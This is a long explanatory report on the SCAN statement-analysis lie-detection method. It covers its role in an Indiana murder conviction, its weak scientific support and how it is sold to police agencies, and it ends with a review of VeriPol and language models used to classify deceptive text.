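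A detective who trusts a SCAN verdict of deception will enter the interview more suspicious of the suspect, and experiments show that suspicion changes how people ask questions. In 2003 the psychologists Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky had 52 interrogators each question one suspect about a mock theft. They led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others to expect that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, particularly when the suspect was innocent. Neutral observers who listened to recordings thought the suspects in this group sounded more defensive, so the expectation of guilt had helped to produce behaviour that seemed to confirm it.

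Detectives questioned Joyner on video two days after they learned of Hernandez's disappearance. He indicated four times in about half an hour that he wanted to consult a lawyer, but he never got one. When he later asked how long he had to stay, a detective answered, "Until you tell me where she's at." The detective was assuming that Joyner was guilty. SCAN may not have influenced him, because Rezutko could have written his report after the interview, but a verdict of "deceptive" encourages detectives to make the same assumption. *Kwetsbare hackers in het politieverhoor* (2023), a Dutch work on vulnerable hacking suspects, points out that neutral questioning gives the best chance of an accurate statement. It also warns that false information from a suspect can misdirect an inquiry.

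During the interview Joyner signed forms allowing a search of his apartment and car. That evening technicians took his rubbish and the black plastic bag lining the bin. In April a farmer found Hernandez's body with a black plastic bag around her head, and a state laboratory technician concluded that the two bags had once been connected. That conclusion became the most important evidence against Joyner.

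The police apparently searched only one suspect's home, so they had no bag from the other suspect's home to compare. If that bag had matched too, the match with Joyner's bag would have meant much less. The statistician Alicia Carriquiry told the reporters that it would take an examination of "thousands and thousands" of bags to begin to show how likely such similarities were.

The prosecution also relied on a former cellmate of Joyner's, who said Joyner had talked about disposing of the body. In a letter to the prosecutor, the cellmate wrote that he had been "instructed" to get information from Joyner. Prosecutors said he had acted on his own initiative. A judge released the cellmate early after the prosecutor cited his help in the case.

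Suspicion can also affect how investigators judge evidence they already have. In a 2008 study by Karl Ask, Anna Rebelius and Pär Anders Granhag, police trainees rated evidence that contradicted their suspicion as less reliable than evidence that supported it, and the gap was wider for a witness's account than for DNA. In the Elkhart case, a young man said that, days before the farmer found the body, he had seen a white driver drop a large object in a black bag in the same area. His account pointed away from Joyner, who is black. The police had some reason to doubt it, since plants had grown over the body, but detectives who had not settled on a suspect might have given it more weight.

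A jury convicted Joyner in 1994 after the judge excluded most of the evidence about the other suspect. The prosecutor had argued in court that the police had eliminated that man as a suspect. SCAN had helped the police reach that conclusion, though it was not part of the evidence at trial. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1997 because of the judge's ruling. A second jury convicted Joyner in 1998, and he lost his appeal in 2000. In 2019 he was in prison, due for release the following year, and still maintained his innocence. There have been no reports since then of a court reopening the case.

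### Why courts rarely examine SCAN

American judges usually assess a forensic method when one side offers its results as proof and the other side objects. If the police use SCAN only to decide whom to investigate, no one offers its results as proof, so judges don't assess it. Joyner's lawyer could question Rezutko about the method, but the judge had no SCAN testimony to exclude. ProPublica searched databases of legal opinions from around the country and found very few opinions that mentioned SCAN.

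A prosecutor who did offer a SCAN verdict would face serious obstacles. Under one long-standing test, courts admit a method's results only if scientists in the field generally accept the method. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) traces this test to 1923, when a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique lacked that acceptance. Federal judges now apply a broader test, named after the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, and also consider whether researchers have tested the method and how often it gives wrong results.

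SCAN would probably fail the older test. For *Centre for Policing and Security* (2021), an article in the journal *Panopticon*, Bogaard, Verschuere and Meijer asked 55 researchers who had published on verbal lie detection for their opinion of SCAN. Of the 25 who answered, 22 called it pseudoscience and 24 thought it unfit to be taught as an investigative tool. The survey is limited because fewer than half replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a lawyer would struggle to use these answers to show general acceptance.

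Detectives can use SCAN to choose a suspect without going through a court hearing. Evidence offered at trial can face a demanding hearing under the *Daubert* test, even when it is a single result. In 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee held a two-day hearing on a brain scan that a defendant wanted to use as evidence of his honesty. Three experts testified, and the court kept the scan out of the trial.

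One exception is a 1997 trial in North Carolina, in which the state charged a foster mother with child abuse. A social worker trained in SCAN had analysed her answers to a questionnaire. According to a local newspaper's account cited by ProPublica, the social worker testified that trivial remarks such as "I brushed my teeth" signalled deception, and that writing "the baby" instead of "my baby" or the child's name indicated abuse. But a foster mother has an obvious reason not to write "my baby". Some spectators rolled their eyes at the testimony, and the trial ended in an acquittal.

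The acquittal doesn't show what the jury thought of SCAN, because jurors may have found the rest of the case weak. No higher court would review the testimony, since American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal.

No reported ruling appears to decide whether SCAN is admissible, but courts have ruled on similar expert opinions. In the California Court of Appeal's *In re Amber B* (1987), a psychologist who had examined a three-year-old testified that someone had sexually molested her. The court reversed the decision against the father. It required proof that the psychologist's technique was generally accepted as reliable "in the scientific community in which it was developed". That wording would be hard to apply to SCAN, because a former polygraph examiner developed it from his own experience.

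### Does it help as a source of questions?

SCAN's defenders can argue that a method for finding leads doesn't have to meet the standard for courtroom evidence. Detectives also follow anonymous tips and hunches, and nobody expects a tip to have a known error rate. LSI says physical evidence or a confession settles each case. The Texas Rangers, who have sent dozens of people on SCAN courses, told ProPublica that they treat every interviewing technique as one tool among several and must independently corroborate statements and confessions.

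This is a reasonable defence of using SCAN to prepare questions. If an analyst notices that a man's statement skips an hour, and the man then produces a receipt for a meal, the suspicion has taken only a few minutes of his time. Smith, too, saw a possible use for the method early in an investigation. Joyner's answer contained good questions of this sort, such as which bar he had gone to and who the girlfriend was. Agencies that want only questions could forbid their analysts to write "truthful" or "deceptive" in a report.

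Checking is less likely to catch the mistake when SCAN wrongly clears someone, because detectives then have less reason to keep investigating. LSI's website advertises less checking as a saving, saying that students have got so much information from people that "costly and time-consuming outside investigation was reduced to a minimum". An agency that does less outside investigation will find fewer of SCAN's mistakes.

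The checks must also be independent of the verdict. A confession is not independent if the detective got it by insisting that the analysis had exposed a lie. Even physical evidence can be one-sided when the police search only one suspect's home. A fairer approach would be to list what to verify for every suspect before anyone reads the SCAN report, then check every item whatever the verdict.

To test whether SCAN produces better questions, researchers could ask volunteers to write about an afternoon that hidden cameras had recorded, and have some of them conceal part of it. Half of the interviewers would prepare with SCAN, and the other half would spend the same time reading the statement carefully. The researchers would count how many new and correct facts each group obtained, how much time it wasted on false leads, and how many honest people it accused. To find out whether the SCAN course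 was worth the money, agencies would also need to compare it with an equally long course in ordinary interviewing.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. Despite its title, *SCAN as an investigative tool* did not measure how much information interviewers obtained, though it concluded that SCAN was not good enough for police practice. The low agreement among its raters also affects interview questions, because two analysts who mark different passages will ask about different things.

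Users cite their experience instead. Travis Marsh, a sheriff's captain in the county south of Elkhart, told a reporter that he had used SCAN in dozens of cases and that it had pointed him in the right direction more often than not. He also called it "a faith-based system". A sergeant once tested him with statements by the victim, the suspect and a witness in a burglary. Marsh correctly concluded that the suspect was the victim's former lover, though he had not known the women's sexual orientation. This is a more relevant test than a count of confessions, because the sergeant already knew the answer. But it was a single case, and another officer might have guessed the relationship from the same statements.

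### Personal versions and Belgian rules

Any test of SCAN as a source of questions would also have to specify which version to test. Goormans, Lore Mergaerts and Christophe Vandeviver reviewed the literature and surveyed 35 practitioners and 13 scholars about how people see and use the method. They found that each practitioner had adapted it and used only parts of it. An officer may therefore have dropped the criteria that seemed silly and kept a few habits, such as asking about gaps. That could be an improvement, but the officer's good results would be weak evidence about the method LSI teaches. Vrij told ProPublica that such differences are "very dangerous", because the outcome depends more on the user than on the tool.

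The practitioners were also reluctant to give SCAN up. The survey was too small and selective to show how common this reluctance is among police officers, but the dispute over SCAN courses in Belgium suggests that some feel strongly about it. Bogaard and colleagues published their survey of researchers as part of a call for the Centre for Policing and Security, a Belgian training organisation, to stop teaching SCAN. They pointed out that the Centre's statutes required courses of an academic standard. In the next issue of the same journal, Marc Bockstaele, a former chief commissioner of police, published an article whose title means "Witch hunt on SCAN".

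Goormans and two colleagues found that SCAN conflicts with Belgian rules on police questioning, a problem that would remain even if the method produced good leads. Suspects in Belgium may consult a lawyer before a police interview and have one present during it. A questionnaire that asks a suspect whether he caused a woman's disappearance is hard to distinguish from an interview, even if he fills it in alone. If the police sent it to him before he had spoken to a lawyer, they could deprive him of legal advice when he needed it most.

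SCAN also fits badly with Belgian efforts to make interviews less accusatory, because an officer who has just read that a suspect's statement is deceptive will find it harder to keep an open mind. *How police officers experience suspect interviews* surveyed 130 Flemish-speaking officers and 47 who spoke French or German. Their answers suggested that officers were following guidelines for preventing false confessions more closely, though some still used accusatory tactics.

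The lawyer's advice could even make an honest client look worse to an analyst. Sapir wants a statement in the writer's own words, but a careful lawyer may tell a client to add "as far as I remember" wherever he isn't certain, and SCAN counts that phrase as a sign of deception.

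## How SCAN was sold and why agencies kept buying it

In 2019 LSI's website listed 417 American agencies whose staff had taken its training. They ranged from small-town police departments to the military and came from 49 states and the District of Columbia. ProPublica found more buyers in purchasing databases and public records, so the true number was higher, though it was a small share of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States. An agency that bought the training may not use SCAN much. In Elkhart, the last officer with the training had retired by 2019.

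Police in Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Belgium, the Netherlands, Israel, South Africa, Singapore and Australia have also taken the training. Much of the evidence for SCAN's popularity comes from a seminar Vrij gave in the summer of 2006 to about 100 criminal investigators from several countries. He asked which lie-detection tool they used most and was surprised that SCAN was the most common answer on both sides of the Atlantic. He had not planned to cover SCAN in his 2008 textbook because there was so little research on it, but he added a chapter after hearing this.

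People who attend a seminar with a lie-detection researcher may not be typical investigators, and their most frequent answer may not be the majority's. Snook (2013) repeats an estimate by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher that SCAN is the lie-detection method police use most worldwide. Nobody appears to have published a count to confirm this, and many US federal agencies use the polygraph.

### What agencies paid

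ProPublica obtained documents from 40 state and local agencies that had bought the training, and found federal contracts as well. The table shows some of these purchases.

| Buyer | Year | What it bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 2014 | Training | $132,500 |
| Defense Department | 2015 | Training, in two contracts | $97,000 |
| Defense Department | 2014 | Training | At least $41,000 |
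| Defense Department | 2012 | Training | $16,320 |
| Louisville police, Kentucky | 2017 | Training for 12 officers | $5,000 |
| Texas Rangers | 2017 | Training for 26 people | $4,999, plus $10,265 for travel |
| Madison, New Jersey | 2014 | Training for five officers | $2,500 |
| FBI | 2018 | Training | At least $1,800 |
| Franklin County sheriff, Ohio | 2017 | Training for four detectives | $999.99 |

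The local agencies paid between about $190 and $500 per person. *L.S.I. SCAN*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, quotes an older advertisement that offered 32 hours of training for $600. The Rangers spent twice as much on travel as on the course. In July 2019 they sent another 17 people, for about $10,000 including travel. These are small items in a police budget, and an agency that pays $1,000 for a course is unlikely to commission a study of it first.

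The federal contracts were large enough to justify some checking, but the Defense Department awarded its own without competitive bidding. According to the purchasing data, this was because the training had only one source. That is true in the sense that LSI is the company that sells SCAN. But if the department had invited offers for the best way to judge written statements, LSI would have had to compete with trainers in other methods, and someone might have asked for its results. A Pentagon spokesperson said the contracts were for two offices that work on drug trafficking and terrorism.

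### The sales pitch

LSI promises investigators fast answers with little effort. Its website describes the method in three steps, which are to give the subject pen and paper, ask for a written version of what happened, then "analyze the statement and solve the case". The older advertisement promised investigators that they would have "already solved the case" while their colleagues were still looking for physical evidence. That promise is hard to reconcile with LSI's later claim that physical evidence or a confession settled every case.

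The Skeptic's Dictionary also reproduces an example of how the method solves a case. A bank teller had to explain why $5,000 had turned up in the wrong locker. She wrote about a "bundle" and "currency", then said she had no knowledge of "the missing money". According to the analysis, bank employees handle currency but only money can be spent, so the teller had incriminated herself. But anyone whose employer has just asked about missing money might repeat the phrase. The example includes no confession or other evidence of her guilt.

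The website also says that police can fax a questionnaire to a hundred people at once, and that an investigator can then review the answers and solve the case in less than an hour. That leaves less than 36 seconds for each questionnaire, although SCAN analysts are supposed to circle every pronoun and colour in the text. If one of the hundred people is guilty, even an investigator with the 95% accuracy that LSI claims would accuse about five innocent people as well as the culprit. An investigator using the cross-validated formula from the 2016 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, which misclassified 47% of the true statements, would accuse about 47 innocent people.

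In a flyer addressed to training officers, LSI promises to turn every investigator into a "walking polygraph". The comparison makes SCAN sound like an established technology that needs no equipment. But the U.S. National Academy of Sciences advised the federal government not to use the polygraph to screen employees for security risks, because the results were too inaccurate.

LSI's website has dozens of unsigned testimonials. One former student writes that since the course "everybody I meet just walks up to me and confesses!" Buyers can't ask these people what happened in their cases, and the page has no testimonials from dissatisfied students. With the tens of thousands of past students it says it has, LSI could easily collect a few dozen genuine success stories even if SCAN didn't work.

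Students who complete the course receive a certificate with a gold seal and a line from Deuteronomy in English and Hebrew: "Then shalt thou inquire, and make search, and ask diligently." The certificate doesn't show that they can tell true statements from false ones. In his 2008 book, Vrij notes that some SCAN users are probably better than others, but that no method exists for telling which.

Police officers do much of the selling. Brian Burzynski, a company commander in the Texas Rangers, took the course in 1997 and 1998, including the advanced part at Sapir's home. In 2017 he recommended it to his fellow majors in an email, calling Sapir "a true master at detecting deception" and his technique "way better than a polygraph". The Rangers sent 26 people to the course that December. A detective bureau in New Jersey promoted the course to other departments the same year, writing that it "will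 help you know immediately when someone is being deceptive".

Such recommendations probably persuade police more than an advertising flyer does, because an officer has no product to sell and his colleagues trust his experience. But Burzynski could judge only whether the course had seemed useful in his own cases, and like any other user, he would have had trouble noticing his mistakes.

Public bodies also help advertise and arrange SCAN courses. Bingamon (2020), in *ARIC Trainings Teach Cops and Informants Junk Science*, reports that an intelligence centre in Austin, Texas, promoted a SCAN course in July 2019 and the county sheriff's office hosted it. The flyer for the course became public when hackers leaked files from this centre and others like it. Some of the Rangers trained in Austin that month, probably on the same course. When a sheriff's office hosts a course, officers elsewhere may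 assume that someone there has checked it.

LSI can attract such buyers without publishing data. At the course in Ghent where Sapir told Bogaard he would not release his figures, the other students were Dutch and Belgian police officers. Over lunch she asked them in Dutch, which Sapir doesn't speak, whether they believed what he was teaching. Most did and thought it looked promising.

### The government review of 2016

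In 2009 President Barack Obama barred federal agents from using waterboarding and similar methods, and set up a task force to study which interrogation techniques work. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group began work in January 2010 and commissioned research that led to more than 100 peer-reviewed publications. In September 2016 the group published *Interrogation: A Review of the Science*, whose fourth chapter covers lie detection.

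The chapter's one paragraph on SCAN says the method "is widely employed in spite of a lack of supporting research." The paragraph adds that the studies supporters usually cite "lacked ground truth" and that SCAN did no better than chance in a laboratory test.

The review contrasts SCAN with Reality Monitoring, which investigators rarely use even though it did better in the same test. The difference makes more sense from a buyer's point of view, because LSI offers a three-day course with a manual, a certificate and a famous teacher. Reality Monitoring has no agreed cut-off, so it gives a detective no simple verdict to take into the interview.

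The footnote that names the FBI, the CIA and Army intelligence as users of SCAN also mentions social workers, lawyers and fire investigators, and lists 11 countries where people use the method. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016) took the same 11 countries from LSI's website for *Strong, but Wrong*, so the footnote may partly repeat the company's account of its customers.

The claim about the three American agencies has better support. According to its foreword, the FBI, the CIA and an Army intelligence office read the review before publication, and the sentence naming them stayed in. The FBI bought training from LSI again in 2018, two years after the review appeared.

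The review did not stop every FBI office from buying SCAN, but that purchase is little evidence of the FBI's policy. At the prices local agencies paid, $1,800 would cover four to nine people. A single office may have placed the order without anyone there having read page 38 of the review. The FBI told ProPublica that it uses a variety of tools and would not discuss particular contracts. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any records about SCAN training.

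The review contains no instruction to agencies to stop using SCAN. According to its foreword, it is not a manual or a guide for practitioners. It lists interrogation practices that have scientific support, and SCAN is not among them. One listed practice is to ask for a detailed account and look for spontaneous corrections in it. Sapir's course also teaches interrogators to look for these corrections, but to draw the opposite conclusion from them.

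The same chapter shows that federal agencies can keep using a method long after scientists have warned against it. It quotes the National Academy's advice on the polygraph and then names about ten federal bodies that still use the instrument, including the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Secret Service. The polygraph has much more research behind it than SCAN, and the academy's advice concerned only employee screening. But nobody had to act on the scientists' advice in either case.

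### Why users rarely find out that they are wrong

To learn from experience, an officer has to find out soon after each interview whether the suspect told the truth. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues point out that in real police work this feedback is late, incomplete or missing. They cite research in which lie-detection training worked best when it combined information, practice with examples, and feedback.

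A training course could provide the feedback that police work doesn't, since the teacher can choose statements already known to be true or false. At least one former student remembers a course that did this badly. Baltimore City Police History's *Statement Analysis* describes how Kenny Driscoll, a Baltimore police officer (not the Driscoll of the 1994 field study), discovered SCAN in 1992. His department had never heard of it and refused to pay for the course, so he paid with compensation for an injury at work.

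Driscoll judged every practice statement correctly. He realised that none of them had been truthful only later, when he couldn't find any deception in a real suspect's statement. A student who called every statement deceptive without reading it would also have scored 100%. Students could have left convinced of their skill without seeing an honest statement that contained a missing pronoun or a crossed-out word. This is one man's memory of a course in the early 1990s, and LSI may have changed the exercises since.

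Officers had found the suspect in a car 45 minutes after its owner reported a carjacking. Driscoll read the suspect's statement several times and found nothing wrong with it. He then asked the owner to write a statement, found signs of deception and confronted him, and the owner admitted that there had been no carjacking. If the story is accurate, the method helped free an innocent man, and Driscoll's belief in it is easy to understand. Since the owner's story was false, another detective might have got the same result by asking him a few questions.

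The case also helped Driscoll's career. He moved to a major crimes unit, where he spent ten years and won four of his six Officer of the Year awards. His website describes several more confessions and solved cases, but no case in which SCAN misled him. There may have been none, but mistakes would have been much harder for him to notice than successes.

Some suspects may confess because they believe SCAN works. The Skeptic's Dictionary argues that lie-detection tools "work" partly by intimidating people who think the tools can detect lies. A detective who tells a guilty man that scientific analysis has shown his statement to be deceptive may get a confession whether or not the analysis was sound. The detective will then remember the case as a success for SCAN. The same bluff can also frighten an innocent person into confessing.

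Successes can add to the method. According to the Baltimore site, Sapir included several of Driscoll's observations in LSI's training, such as one about the difference between writing "here" and "there". LSI seems to have no similar way to drop a criterion that fails, because users who relied on the criterion would rarely learn that it had failed.

### Whether SCAN matches what police already believe

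SCAN may be popular because its criteria sound right to police officers. To test this, Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 95 Dutch detectives and interrogators and 104 students. They described 28 features of a statement, with an example of each, and asked whether liars show the feature more often than truth tellers, less often or equally often, or whether the respondent didn't know. None of the officers reported any training in lie detection, so SCAN courses had not shaped their answers.

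Eight of the features appear only in SCAN. As a group, the officers agreed with Sapir on three of them. They thought that liars say less about the main event, pace the story less closely to the time that passed, and use the first person and past tense less. On the use of first person and past tense, 56% of the officers said they didn't know, and only 20% gave SCAN's answer.

The officers saw no clear difference between liars and truth tellers on four other features: introductions of people, missing information, pronouns and changes in language. On the eighth, direct denials, they took the opposite view from Sapir and thought that liars deny the allegation more often. This criterion had the best record in the field studies.

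Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues concluded that intuitive appeal does not explain SCAN's popularity. However, they did not count the criteria that SCAN shares with other methods, and the officers clearly agreed with Sapir on one of these. Forty-five percent thought that liars claim more memory lapses, while 22% thought they claim fewer. More officers also associated irrelevant details with lying than with telling the truth, but this result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A new student would therefore find some of the course familiar, but would have to learn much of it from Sapir.

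The researchers suggest that SCAN may also appeal to detectives because its manual describes the criteria only vaguely. A detective can adapt a vague criterion to suit his own ideas about lying. He may then feel that the method confirms what he has always known, even if a clear description of the same criterion would not have convinced him. The questionnaire could not test this because it gave everyone clear descriptions.

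Steven Drizin, a Northwestern University law professor who specialises in wrongful convictions, gave ProPublica a different explanation. He thinks many officers believe they can tell very accurately when someone is lying, and that tools like SCAN confirm this belief. The Dutch officers were less confident, rating their own ability at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while the students rated theirs at 4.2. Officers with longer careers rated themselves slightly higher. But American officers may be more confident, and those who sign up for a SCAN course may differ from their colleagues, so Drizin could still be right about SCAN's buyers.

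Officers may also buy a course because they have few ideas about how to analyse a written statement and welcome a system with circles, colours and rules. Before showing the officers the list of features, the researchers asked them for good signs of lying. About four fifths of the answers concerned behaviour, such as avoiding eye contact or sweating. The only sign in a person's words that many officers mentioned was self-contradiction.

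### Who pays for a mistake

SCAN training costs an agency a few hundred dollars per officer. If the method then points to the wrong person, that person suffers most of the harm and may be searched, interrogated or jailed. A crime victim may also suffer if the police wrongly clear the culprit. The agency loses some working time, but it can't weigh that loss against the price of the course unless the mistake comes to light.

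Lawsuits can change this. According to the Baltimore site, the maker of a voice stress analyser, a device that supposedly detects lies from stress in the voice, settled a lawsuit alleging that it was liable for harm to three suspects in the murder of 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe. The suspects had confessed during tests with the device, and a judge later found the confessions false. No similar lawsuit against LSI appears to have become public. Such a suit would be hard to bring because a wrongly suspected person may never learn that a SCAN analysis prompted the suspicion.

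Agencies have sometimes made it harder to find out who has been trained in SCAN. A New Jersey prosecutor's office gave ProPublica records of its SCAN training but withheld the names of staff who attended, to protect people "with this specialized skill". Pennsylvania's attorney general also kept the names secret, citing undercover work. The Virginia State Police estimated that its records would cost $35,007.09, while no other agency asked for more than $100. There may have been good reasons for some of this secrecy, but a defence lawyer who doesn't know that a detective has taken the course is unlikely to ask about it.

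No one has to check whether SCAN works. Purchasing officials checked whether another company sold the same training, and courts seldom see the analyses. State training bodies can register a SCAN course, as Michigan's has done, which gives it official standing. American police can buy a lie-detection course without the regulatory approval that a new medical test needs before doctors can use it.

### Criticism in the Netherlands and Belgium

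The most organised resistance has come from Dutch and Belgian researchers. In their 2021 article in *Panopticon*, Bogaard and colleagues trace the criticism to 2002, when three Spanish psychologists found no evidence that SCAN could distinguish lies from truths and questioned its usefulness. In 2008 a report for the Dutch research programme Politie en Wetenschap (Police and Science) concluded that the method lacked a scientific basis. Neither review ruled out that SCAN worked, because there were so few good studies.

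This was a fair conclusion at the time, but it gave agencies an excuse to keep buying SCAN, since they could say that nobody had proved it useless. That excuse was much weaker after the experiments of 2012 to 2016, and researchers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Israel advised against using the method. In 2016 Bogaard and two colleagues published an article in *Panopticon* whose title means "Screening with SCAN? Rather not". Marc Bockstaele, the former police commissioner who later called the criticism a witch hunt, replied in the same journal in 2019.

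The 2021 article targeted the annual SCAN course of the Centre for Policing and Security in Belgium. The Centre advertised SCAN as a way to discover whether a person was trying to mislead, what information they were holding back, and whether they might have been involved in a crime. The researchers wanted the course to end at once. The 25 lie-detection experts in their survey had given SCAN an average rating of −59 on a scale from −100 (pseudoscientific) to +100 (scientific).

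Bogaard and colleagues say that low accuracy alone does not make a method pseudoscience, because scientific theories and tests often fail, and researchers then revise or abandon them. They think SCAN became pseudoscience because it was presented as scientific but its strong assumptions did not change after experiments contradicted them. By this standard, LSI could still have responded to the first failed tests by dropping the weakest criteria or publishing its own data.

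The Centre does not appear to have announced an end to the course, even though the researchers appealed to its own statutes. The practitioners in Goormans's 2024 survey were still reluctant to give up SCAN.

### What is on sale in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Michigan State Police still had a web page, *Basic and Advanced SCAN*, offering both courses online. According to the page, the basic course will show students whether a subject is truthful or deceptive, what the subject is concealing, and whether the subject was involved in the crime. A Skeptic's Dictionary page last updated in 2010 quotes the same three promises from LSI's advertising. Michigan detectives who have taken the basic course get priority for places on the advanced one. The police page gives no course dates, so it does not show how many people took part in 2025, but more than two dozen members of the force attended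 LSI workshops in 2018.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's training catalogue also still lists SCAN. Its entry, *LSI Basic Course on SCAN* (2008), describes 26 hours of instruction over three days and was marked "Active" in August 2026. But the entry is old, and officials may never have removed it. Neither the catalogue nor the Michigan page mentions any evidence of SCAN's accuracy.

No public figures appear to exist for LSI's sales in 2025 or 2026, and no agency appears to have announced that it dropped SCAN because of the research. Elkhart's police may have stopped using it simply because their trained officers left. A lieutenant said "That's hard to tell" when a reporter asked in 2019 whether the department would use SCAN again.

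Other companies and academies sell similar courses, so an agency could stop buying from LSI and still teach much the same thing. Public Agency Training Council sells a 12-hour online course, *Investigative Statement Analysis*, which it promises will reveal deception in spoken or written statements. Students must bring highlighters in blue, green, yellow, pink and orange, which are five of the six colours in SCAN's key. In November 2025, SAC First Responders Academy in Texas held a two-day course called *Analysis of the Written Statement*. The academy offered police officers the "Cheat Code" for detecting deception and reported the 16 hours to the state for their training records.

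Some of these courses emphasize questions more than verdicts. CJI's *Advanced Investigative Statement Analysis*, held in April 2026, teaches investigators to examine a person's exact words "for the purpose of conducting more in-depth interviews". It still covers gaps in time and communication verbs, two things SCAN analysts look for, and how people may convey deception. None of these courses uses the name SCAN, and their accuracy would need to be tested separately. But there is no obvious reason to expect more accuracy than SCAN's from a course that teaches investigators to read the same kinds of features in the same way.

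911 call analysis applies a similar idea to recordings of emergency calls. Tracy Harpster, a former deputy police chief from Ohio, teaches detectives and prosecutors to listen for signs that the person reporting a death is the killer, such as irrelevant details or a failure to ask for help straight away. He and Susan Adams, the former FBI instructor whose statement analysis resembles SCAN, developed the list of signs from 100 calls. Unlike Sapir, they published a study that others could try to repeat. Later researchers, including some at the FBI, could not confirm that the signs reliably identify killers, but by then police around the country had taken the course.

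## Software that judges whether people's statements are true

Some companies now sell statement analysis as software, so buyers no longer have to send anyone on a course. The user pastes in a text and gets a score within seconds. A computer can apply the same rules in the same way to every statement, which corrects one of SCAN's faults, but the rules themselves may be as poor as Sapir's.

### From labelled examples to a score

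*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on programs that detect lies in text. Most researchers build these programs in the same way. To build one, the bicycle insurer would collect old claims, label each as true or false, and use software to turn the texts into numbers, for instance by counting words. A training procedure would then adjust the weight given to each number so that false claims tend to get high totals and true claims low ones.

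Suppose the procedure assigns +0.9 to the word "insurance", −0.7 to a frame number and −0.4 to a named companion. A new claim containing all three totals −0.2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), converts this to 0.45, which the insurer reads as a 45% chance that the claim is false. The insurer also has to choose the score above which it investigates claims. It would pay this claim if the threshold were 0.5, but investigate it if the threshold were 0.4.

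Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need less preparation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using them. In zero-shot use, the user describes the task and asks for a verdict. In few-shot use, the user also gives a few example statements with the correct answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model using many labelled statements.

The labels that mark statements as true or false are often doubtful. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 36 (12%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 75, the researchers had inferred the labels, sometimes from other people's impressions of the statements. A program trained on such impressions learns what sounds suspicious to people and may consistently repeat their mistakes.

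The cues are also weak, and researchers don't always agree on whether a cue points to lying or to truth. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists a lack of "exclusive" words such as "but" and "without" among the commonly cited signs of lying, on the reasoning that drawing contrasts takes mental effort. But in the meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues describe, liars used more of these words. That difference (0.31 standard deviations) would allow only about 56% correct decisions under the bell-curve assumption. A program can do better by combining many cues, but Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that even a good combination would reach only about 68%.

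### VeriPol and the Spanish police

In 2018 Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, a program for detecting false reports of violent robbery, and said it was more than 90% accurate. Cardiff University's announcement of the tool, *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018), gives its accuracy as over 80%.

VeriPol's developers trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, of which they counted 588 as false, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). VeriPol rated a report as more likely to be false if it contained words such as "lawyer", "insurance", "backpack" and "iPhone", and more likely to be true if it mentioned a bus, a number plate or the robber's beard. Some of this is plausible, since people who invent a robbery often want an insurance payment. But thieves also steal iPhones from backpacks, so a true report can contain the same words.

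The developers tested VeriPol in police stations in Málaga and Murcia in June 2017. In 83.54% of the reports that it marked as false, the complainant later confessed to lying. This result has the same weakness as the coin that picked burglars, because police had a reason to press the people VeriPol had marked. The figure also doesn't measure how many false reports VeriPol missed.

SCAN analysts insist on the writer's own words, but in Spain police officers wrote the robbery reports, so VeriPol was analysing their choice of words as well as the complainant's story. Researchers at the University of Valencia pointed this out in a critical report in September 2024. They also objected to the tool's underlying assumption that 57% of violent robbery reports are false. Its developers had based this assumption on the large number of unsolved robberies, but a robbery can also go unsolved because the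 robber got away.

The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The Interior Ministry told Civio that the tool lacked validity in court proceedings, while the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford attributes the decision to changes in EU regulation. Neither explanation mentions VeriPol failing a test. Civio had asked for the tool's technical details in 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to supply them, but the ministry sent links to press releases.

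### How accurate the programs are

In Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis, programs classified an average of 74% of statements correctly when half were false. That is far better than people do unaided and about as good as CBCA or RM. Loconte and colleagues argue that software is the best method available because it can match trained human coders and process many more statements.

Researchers tested most of these programs on statements from the same collection used to train them, which is an easier task than police work would involve. They tested only 24% on a separate collection, where accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower on average. Accuracy fell much further in some earlier studies. For example, programs that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

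A program can do well within one collection by detecting something other than lying. A quarter of the 289 reports used a set of hotel reviews that took genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from people paid to write them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. A program trained on this set may have learned to tell travellers from paid writers.

Miah and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested several models on these reviews, on testimony from court trials, and on descriptions of people the speakers liked or disliked. The researchers gave the first three models in the table a few examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model.

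| Model | Hotel reviews | Court testimony | Descriptions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62.9% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 64.8% | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Accuracy was lowest on the descriptions, for which researchers had told the same people when to lie and when to tell the truth. The court figures are higher, but their labels came mainly from the verdicts. If a jury disbelieved an honest defendant because he sounded evasive, a model that labelled his testimony deceptive for the same reason would be scored as correct. RoBERTa's 67.9% accuracy on the descriptions suggests that they contain some usable clues to deception, though the researchers didn't test the model on statements from another source.

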